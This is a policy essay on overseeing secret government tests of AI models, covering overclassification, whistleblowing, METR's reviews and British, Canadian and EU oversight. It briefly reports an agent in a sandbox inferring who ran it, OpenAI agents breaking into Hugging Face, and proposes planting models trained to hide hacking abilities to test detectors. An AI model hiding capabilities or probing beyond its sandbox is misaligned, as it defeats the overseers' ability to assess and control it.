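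Congress can also ask the Public Interest Declassification Board, which has five members chosen by the President and four by congressional leaders, to assess whether a record's classification is justified. The board only makes recommendations to the President, and these can have little force. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) shows that, more than two decades after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the board was still pressing for the release of a 7,000-word intelligence summary that the official inquiry had wanted published.

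### How much is overclassified?

Nearly everyone who has studied official secrecy thinks officials classify too much, but nobody has a good measurement of how much. In 2004 a senior Pentagon official, Carol Haave, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the inquiry into the September 11 attacks, said three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Both had seen a great deal of classified material, but their figures were impressions and were not based on a sample.

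The panel's decisions look like better evidence, because officials read each document closely before deciding. In the 2024 fiscal year, they released at least part of 26 of the 33 documents, or 79%. But we can't infer that 79% of the secrets in this year's AI tests are unjustified, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), a small group of researchers dominates the appeals, and they presumably know which refusals look weak. The documents are also old, and one set concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961.

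In the 2024 fiscal year, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, visited five agencies, read 161 classified documents and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Some documents had the wrong declassification date. Most of these are labelling errors, and a badly labelled document can still contain a real secret. Four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets, so the sample is weak evidence about an agency like the NSA that produces its own.

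Its findings on classification guides are more worrying for AI. Inspectors examined nine guides from the State Department, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the Commerce Department (CAISI's parent), and found that eight did not comply with the rules. Three lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the user's judgment. One did not properly specify when the secrecy should end.

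A bad guide matters because staff copy its decisions so many times. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, gives official totals for fiscal year 2016 of 39,240 original decisions to classify something and 55.2 million decisions by staff based on existing ones, or about 1,400 copies for each original. The 2024 report contains no such totals. Counting decisions also doesn't show what fraction of them were illegitimate, as the Federation of American Scientists' *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification* pointed out about the 2005 figures.

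An inspector general could estimate the overclassification rate for the AI tests at fairly low cost. Suppose the testing agencies create several thousand classified documents in a year. The inspector general could draw 200 at random and give each to two cleared readers who did not work on the tests. The readers would judge separately whether releasing the document would do the harm its label implies. If they agreed that 60 of the 200 should be public, the overclassification rate would be about 30%, give or take six points. The inspector general could publish that figure without revealing any of the documents. It would not show whether the tests were good, or whether someone had hidden a result by not writing it down.

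### Are the testers any good?

The watchdogs are better at detecting dishonesty than incompetence. An auditor can confirm that testers followed their procedure without knowing whether it would detect a dangerous model.

The Brennan Center reported in June that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury, which also helps run the tests, lacked the expertise to lead on AI risks. It was less worried about budget cuts at the NSA, but thought a purge of NSA leaders in 2025 could make the agency's work harder.

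An outside team could check the agencies' testing by using models whose hacking abilities it already knew. It could train six of ten such models to hide those abilities, then mix all ten in with ordinary submissions. If the agencies caught only four of the six, an inspector general could publish that score and keep the methods secret. Developers would have to agree to lend the models, and the team would need to keep the testers from guessing which ones were planted.

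### Reporting a buried finding

Some of the best evidence of a dishonest track would come from the people working in it. If a supervisor deleted the power-grid finding from the final report on Heron, a witness's lawful options would depend largely on who employs her.

| Witness | Where she can complain | Route to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| NSA employee | The NSA's inspector general or the Intelligence Community's | The "urgent concern" process |
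| CAISI employee | The Commerce Department's inspector general | The law protects her only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the finding, and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods |
| Engineer whose company works for the NSA under contract | The same offices as the NSA employee | The "urgent concern" process, if the contract qualifies her |
| Engineer whose company only volunteers its models | The Intelligence Community hotline, which anyone can use | None guaranteed |

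Under the urgent-concern process, the Intelligence Community's inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an employee's complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If it doesn't, the employee can still take it to the committees, following the Director's security instructions.

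The inspector general can end the process early by ruling that the complaint is not an "urgent concern". The term covers serious problems with an "intelligence activity", which may not include testing a commercial AI model. Even a complaint that the inspector general finds credible and urgent can be delayed. In 2019 the acting Director withheld one about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine from the committees for weeks.

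From October 2025 to March 2026, the inspector general received seven such complaints and sent none to Congress. Three did not meet the definition, two came from people not entitled to use the process, one person withdrew, and one case was still open. Seven complaints are too few to prove that the process is broken, and some seem weak, including one about an individual's employment dispute.

Two of the rejections would worry an AI whistleblower. In one, the inspector general ruled that the complainant had no direct knowledge of the officials' intentions and was mostly speculating about their motives. A tester who sees a finding disappear from a report may be in the same position. She should note the report's dates and versions, keep those notes on the classified system, and describe what changed instead of guessing why.

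In the other, someone alleged that a defence contractor had used Top Secret information to make products for sale to foreign militaries. The inspector general could not use the urgent-concern process because the complainant's employer was neither part of the intelligence community nor one of its contractors. The office referred the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. An engineer at an AI company that lends models voluntarily would probably face the same obstacle. The hotline, which took 101 complaints from members of the public in those six months, would still take hers, but nobody would have to tell Congress. She should ask for a secure meeting and keep classified information out of ordinary emails and phone calls.

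Retaliation is the other danger. Intelligence staff and contractors who lose a reprisal case at their own agency can ask the Intelligence Community's inspector general for an external panel to review it. In March 2026 the office had 28 requests pending and had closed three in the previous six months. It completed six reprisal investigations in that period and partly upheld the complaint in one of them.

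AI company staff have less protection. California's SB 53 protects some safety employees at the largest developers who report catastrophic risks, but a state cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would stop AI companies from punishing workers who tell federal officials or Congress about security flaws, lawbreaking or serious dangers. The bill appears to have stalled in committee and, like Senator Warner's bill, will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it. It mainly addresses reprisals by employers, so a cleared engineer would still need a lawful way to hand over a classified finding. Congress could provide one by extending the urgent-concern process to anyone who receives classified results under a testing agreement.

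### A private reviewer who saw the withheld evidence

AI companies have begun to let outsiders read secret material and publish a judgement on it. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report with some passages removed, but let METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses AI risks, review the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own.

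They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also said that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested, which readers could not have learned from the published report.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. They also wrote that the review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so they could not have caught anything Anthropic also left out of the internal version.

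METR had much more access for its next review but also had to leave out much more. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had affected the supporting evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

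A classified track could adopt the same rules for a cleared reviewer. An agency could remove facts but not the reviewer's conclusion, and the reviewer could always say whether the missing facts mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes such a statement at the top, telling readers that, except where noted, nothing the four participating companies redacted was important to the conclusions.

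The parallel is imperfect because Anthropic could waive its own secrecy, whereas a government reviewer who publishes a secret by mistake may face prosecution. Anthropic also chose to give METR access. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, although METR's criticism suggests that this pressure is not always decisive. Congress could reduce the pressure on government reviewers by appointing them for a fixed term and giving them a legal right to the files.

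### Signs of failure that outsiders can see

Someone without a clearance can't inspect the tests but can notice what the agencies fail to publish. None of the signs below proves misconduct, and a new programme may show one or two of them for a while. If several last more than a year, Congress should ask an inspector general or the GAO to investigate.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
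| No count of reviews | Officials may be testing few models, or holding some back without telling anyone | Publish yearly totals of models reviewed, delayed and restricted |
| No declassification dates | Staff may be following a guide that keeps everything secret for the longest period | Publish the end date of each classified report, and have the Information Security Oversight Office inspect the guide |
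| Every dissenter is uncleared | Officials may be choosing reviewers who agree with them | Publish the numbers of outsiders nominated, cleared, refused and removed, and let both parties' committee leaders nominate some |
| Watchdog reports with only a title | The watchdog may have found something embarrassing | Require a separate public version of every report |
| Empty seats on oversight boards | Nobody may have the authority to publish criticism | Let remaining members publish reports under their own names when there is no quorum |
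| No complaint ever reaches Congress | The rules may exclude the people who know most | Open the urgent-concern process to AI company staff, and publish the reasons for each rejection |
| No admitted mistakes | Testers may never have checked their own accuracy | Give them models with known abilities and publish the score |

The yearly public count of AI reviews, which De Mooy also proposes, is the easiest remedy to adopt, because intelligence agencies already publish counts of something more sensitive, their surveillance orders. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025* is part of a series that has published figures on secret surveillance every year since 2014.

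Agencies may resist publishing end dates, since a date tied to a particular product's repair could identify the product. They could give only the year.

Clearing dissenters is harder, because officials can always say that a critic failed the vetting for good reasons, and privacy rules may stop them from explaining. One refusal is therefore weak evidence of bias, but if officials cleared nine of ten nominees who supported the testing programme and one of ten who had criticised it, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that they were selecting for opinion. Congress could then have an inspector general compare the files of the critics and the supporters. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee that overclassification thwarts congressional oversight, and proposed that Congress write its own law on classified information. Such a law could give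 those critics a right to appeal to someone outside the agency that refused them.

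## How Britain, Canada and the European Union divide secret and public oversight

The United States put a signals intelligence agency at the centre of its secret AI tests. Britain relies on a civilian institute that tests some of the same models and publishes some of its findings. In Canada, a committee of legislators and a separate expert agency can read nearly all the government's secrets, but neither tests models. The European Union regulates commercial models by law but leaves military and national security uses to its member states.

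### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the Institute in 2023. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when the government announced that it would scrap the department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The British Society for Immunology told its members that the Institute would move there too. The Cabinet Office is a civilian department, but the move brings the testers closer to the Prime Minister, whom the department supports, and to the National Security Secretariat, its unit for coordinating security policy.

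Britain's AI Security Institute shares its findings with AI companies, "national security partners" and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The Institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. Developers, intelligence agencies and the public may each get a different account of the same test.

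The Institute's public account of its tests has become more useful. Its first results, released in May 2024, called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside the Institute knew whether it had tested the latest versions. In 2026 the Institute named Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported a significant improvement in its performance on simulated multi-step attacks. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the Institute had also found that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. CAISI has listed no evaluation of an American model since June, so an American bank may learn more about American models from the British government than from its own.

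The AI Security Institute also publishes some of its mistakes. In April 2026 it described running an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent worked out the Institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. Officials who wanted to avoid embarrassment could have withheld this on security grounds.

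The AI Security Institute says the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing the full scope of its methods and research objectives. It does not say what it has left out of a particular report, or why. Its reasons are probably similar to the reasons for keeping the American test questions secret.

The Institute also needs the companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, points out that the Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. A developer that disliked a published result could refuse to give the Institute access to its next model.

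Anyone can request the Institute's records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. For most national security material, officials must weigh the public interest in release against the danger. But the Act gives absolute protection to information that came from GCHQ or relates to it. If GCHQ wrote half the tasks in a test, a requester could not argue that the public interest favoured releasing them.

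### What the British Parliament can see

The Intelligence and Security Committee is the group of MPs and peers that reads intelligence secrets. The Prime Minister nominates its members after some consultation with the leader of the opposition, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence, the National Cyber Force and three policy bodies, including the National Security Secretariat. It does not oversee the AI Security Institute. If GCHQ helped the Institute test Heron, the fictional American model, the Committee could question GCHQ about its part but would have no authority over the Institute's part.

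The Prime Minister and the Intelligence and Security Committee could close this gap without a new Act, because the Justice and Security Act 2013 allows them to add other security work to the Committee's remit through a memorandum of understanding. Governments have been slow to use this power. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), published in December 2025, the Committee welcomed the "first signs of action" on what it called the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit.

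Before the Committee publishes a report, the Prime Minister can, after consulting it, remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The published version must show that material was removed. Delay can do more damage than redaction. The Committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, partly because a new Committee had to form after the general election. The government must reply to a report within 60 days, but that period starts only when the report is published.

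Ordinary committees of MPs do more of the public work on AI. In October 2026 the Institute gave evidence in public, after former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and four AI companies had testified, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A month earlier, the chair of the science committee had written to Narayan to ask whether developers had to report incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she told him she intended to publish both her questions and his reply.

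These committees can also ask for classified material. In Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 5th December 2023* (2023), a record of proceedings, the government said that classification was not a reason to withhold material from parliamentary committees, and that there were agreed processes for sharing it. But ministers largely control those processes, and a committee can do little about a refusal while the government has a majority.

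Ministers can also publish quickly when they want to. On 29 November the Institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The next day, according to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs, and the government released all four pages that afternoon. Because Burnham was using the letter to open an international discussion about AI, the episode is weak evidence of how a Prime Minister would treat an unwelcome finding.

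### Canada's cleared legislators

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) has up to 11 members, including at most three senators and at most five MPs from the governing party. The Prime Minister recommends who joins, and the government can remove a member at any time. The *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) requires each member to get a security clearance and take an oath.

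In return, members have a legal right to information relevant to their work from any federal department. The main exceptions are Cabinet papers, the identities of secret sources and police investigations that may lead to a prosecution. A minister can also withhold certain operational secrets or block a review of an ongoing operation, but must give the committee reasons.

Canada's Prime Minister can order the committee to remove sensitive passages from a report before it goes to Parliament. Canadian law requires the revised version to be labelled as revised and to indicate the extent of the changes and the reasons for them. The committee must also publish how often ministers used their powers to block a review or refuse information. Both totals were zero in 2025, according to NSICOP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

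Those zeros are encouraging but don't prove that the committee saw everything it needed. The count leaves out material the committee had no right to request, such as Cabinet papers, and a cautious committee might avoid asking for anything a minister would refuse. The committee wants better access and complains that Parliament's review of its Act is three years overdue. The committee formed after the 2025 election met ten times that year, and neither of its current reviews is about AI.

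Publication is slow here as well. In March 2025, the committee gave the Prime Minister a classified report on police and intelligence access to communications. Parliament received the revised version in September, after an election.

### The challenge over immunity

Members of most parliaments can say what they like in debate without facing prosecution. NSICOP's members give up this protection for secrets they learn through the committee, and prosecutors can use their speeches in Parliament as evidence against them. Ryan Alford, a law professor, argued that Parliament could not remove such an old protection by ordinary legislation. A judge in Ontario agreed, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2024.

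On 1 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law by eight votes to one. According to the court's summary in *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), Justice Rowe held for the majority that the constitution lets Parliament define its own privileges. He found the law's limit on them narrow because it applied only to people who chose to join the committee and only to confidential information they got through it.

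Justice Côté dissented because she thought the limit was neither narrow nor clear. She thought it invited the executive to set the boundaries of lawful speech in Parliament, according to BLG's *Loose lips sink ships* (2026). She also objected that the law did not limit protected information to any particular kind.

Her objection is persuasive for AI. The ban covers anything that a department "is taking measures to protect", whether or not an official has classified it. Suppose Canada had a voluntary testing framework like the American one, and officials kept it unpublished but never classified it. A committee member who read out its terms in the House of Commons might face prosecution. Another MP who got the same document from a company could read it out without that risk, because the ban applies only to people who have served on or worked for the committee.

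The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *SCC upholds Trudeau-era law that limits MPs freedom of speech* calls NSICOP a "secret, executive-controlled committee". That description is harsh, since NSICOP publishes reports and counts ministers' refusals, but the Prime Minister does have a great deal of power over its membership and public reports. The best defence of the arrangement is that officials will share more information with people who can't reveal it. The count of zero refusals is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it.

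### Canada's expert reviewers

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), established in 2019, checks whether security work is lawful, reasonable and necessary, and hears complaints from the public. Its work does not depend on legislators finding time for it. It can see everything that departments hold except Cabinet papers. In 2024 its members approved nine reviews, with 67 findings and 45 recommendations.

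On 27 October 2025 the agency wrote to the Prime Minister and 12 other ministers that it was starting a review of AI. Deschamps (2025), in *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, wrote that the agency would study how departments define, use and govern AI in their security work, and might inspect some technical systems itself. The agency published the letter, so Canadians knew about the review early. Its page on the review still listed the status as "In Progress" in December 2025.

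This review covers AI tools that the government uses, such as those that Canada's intelligence service planned to try for transcription and translation, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). It does not cover commercial models before release, but NSIRA can review any federal department's activity that relates to national security. If the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in 2024, secretly tested Heron, NSIRA could examine the test without a change in the law. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee could not do the same, because its remit is limited to a list of organisations.

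### The European Union's exclusion

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 keeps some secrets out of public oversight by exempting, in Article 2(3), AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It does so because the Union's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The exemption applies no matter who does the work, so it covers a private contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence agency.

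How the Act applies to a dual-use product depends on the word "exclusively". Suppose a company sells a tool for analysing satellite images to farmers and to an army. The company must follow the Act because it sells the tool for civilian use, but the army can use it for targeting without following the Act. If the army lends its version to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act covers that use, and the police must make sure that it complies.

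Heron would be harder to exempt. Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, which are finished products, not the general-purpose models inside them. A defence contract would not exempt a developer that sells Heron to the public from the Act's rules on large models. The text is less clear about a model built only for an army.

Those rules require the developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the Union's executive. The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model, and fine a company that refuses. Neither Britain's Institute nor the agencies acting under Executive Order 14409 have these powers. But the Union has no intelligence agency like GCHQ or the NSA, so its regulators depend on member states for much of what they learn about foreign hackers.

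### How EU regulators keep secrets

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential information. This duty covers trade secrets, source code, investigations, national security interests and classified material. Regulators may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

The article also sets up a small classified process within an ordinary regulator. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, they keep the technical documents on their own premises. The regulator's staff can demand immediate access to the documents, but only staff with the right security clearance may read them. These authorities therefore can't use secrecy to avoid inspection.

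The Act does more to protect secrets than to disclose what regulators have withheld. Article 78 does not require a log of redactions or a reason for each one. A journalist who wants the Commission's assessment of a model would have to request it under the EU's general law on access to documents, which has exceptions for public security and commercial interests. But the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose a systemic risk, while the NSA has no such duty for its decisions on covered models.

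### Who oversees the excluded uses

National parliaments, courts and watchdogs have to oversee the uses that the AI Act excludes, and their arrangements differ from country to country. In Germany, a panel of legislators monitors the intelligence services in secret. In the Netherlands, an independent committee reviews whether the services act lawfully and publishes its reports without the secret parts. People in any member state can also go to the European Court of Human Rights after trying their own courts. But none of these bodies has to hold an intelligence agency to the Act's standards for testing or record-keeping.

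Governments may also define national security too broadly. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government that made phone companies hand over data could not avoid EU privacy law merely by citing national security. That ruling may not help much with AI, because the AI Act expressly exempts private companies that do national security work.

Britain is outside the Union but has a similar gap. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that British intelligence agencies appear to use AI widely and almost entirely in secret, and that the government continues to exempt them from many rules. The AI Security Institute's openness about commercial models changes neither the secrecy nor the exemptions.

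### The four systems compared

The Canadian entries in the table describe oversight of security work in general. The European entries describe the AI Act and leave out the uses the Act excludes.

| | United States | Britain | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the secrets | Officials, and outsiders whom an agency sponsors for a clearance | Officials, and members of the Intelligence and Security Committee for the bodies it oversees | All members of NSICOP, and NSIRA's members and staff | Regulators, who need a clearance for some police and migration files |
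| Who decides what to publish | The testing agencies and the White House | The Institute and ministers; the Prime Minister can cut the Committee's reports | The Prime Minister can cut NSICOP's reports; NSIRA consults departments before publishing | The Commission and national regulators |
| Which legislators learn of a secret finding | The intelligence committees, if the test counts as an intelligence activity | Nobody by right, unless it concerns a body that the Committee oversees | NSICOP's members, if they ask | Nobody by right under the AI Act |
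| What the public gets | Reports mainly on Chinese models | Results for some named models, broad trends and some accounts of errors | Labelled revisions, a count of refusals and notice of new reviews | A public threshold and a list of the riskiest models |

The United States lets more legislators see secrets than Britain or Canada does. Senate rules allow any senator to review the classified annex to the yearly intelligence bill, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). In Canada, an MP who is not on the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) has no comparable right. But the senators' right is of little use in overseeing AI if agencies do not report the test results to Congress.

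### What another country could copy

Some of these arrangements depend on a parliamentary system. A British or Canadian Prime Minister usually leads the majority in the lower house, so giving the Prime Minister the power to choose the legislators who read secrets, and to cut material from their reports, is less of a change than it would be in Washington. The Senate Intelligence Committee would lose much of its independence if a President chose its members. Narayan and Burnham also answered to MPs because British ministers sit in Parliament. Congress can question agency heads, but it has no regular session with the President.

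Canada's rule on immunity would also be hard to copy because the US Constitution protects what members say in Congress, and a law removing that protection would face a serious legal challenge. Legislators can read secrets without such a law. Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee do so and keep their immunity for what they say in Parliament.

The European exclusion comes from the division of powers between the Union and its member states. The American federal government is responsible for both commerce and national security, so Congress could apply one set of testing standards to both.

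The foreign practices that would transfer best to the United States are administrative. CAISI could publish results for named American models, as the British Institute does, if the Commerce Secretary allowed it. Congress could require agencies to count how often they refuse its committees, and to label any report from which officials have removed material. The United States could also adopt the European rule that cleared inspectors read sensitive files where the files are kept, which would suit a small regulator without its own secure rooms.

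Giving an American watchdog a remit as broad as NSIRA's would require a new law, but it would help the most. American inspectors general each cover one agency or group of agencies, and the privacy board covers counter-terrorism, so a secret AI test can fall outside the authority of all of them. If Congress gave one watchdog authority over any national security work on AI, officials could not avoid review by moving a test from the NSA to the Commerce Department.
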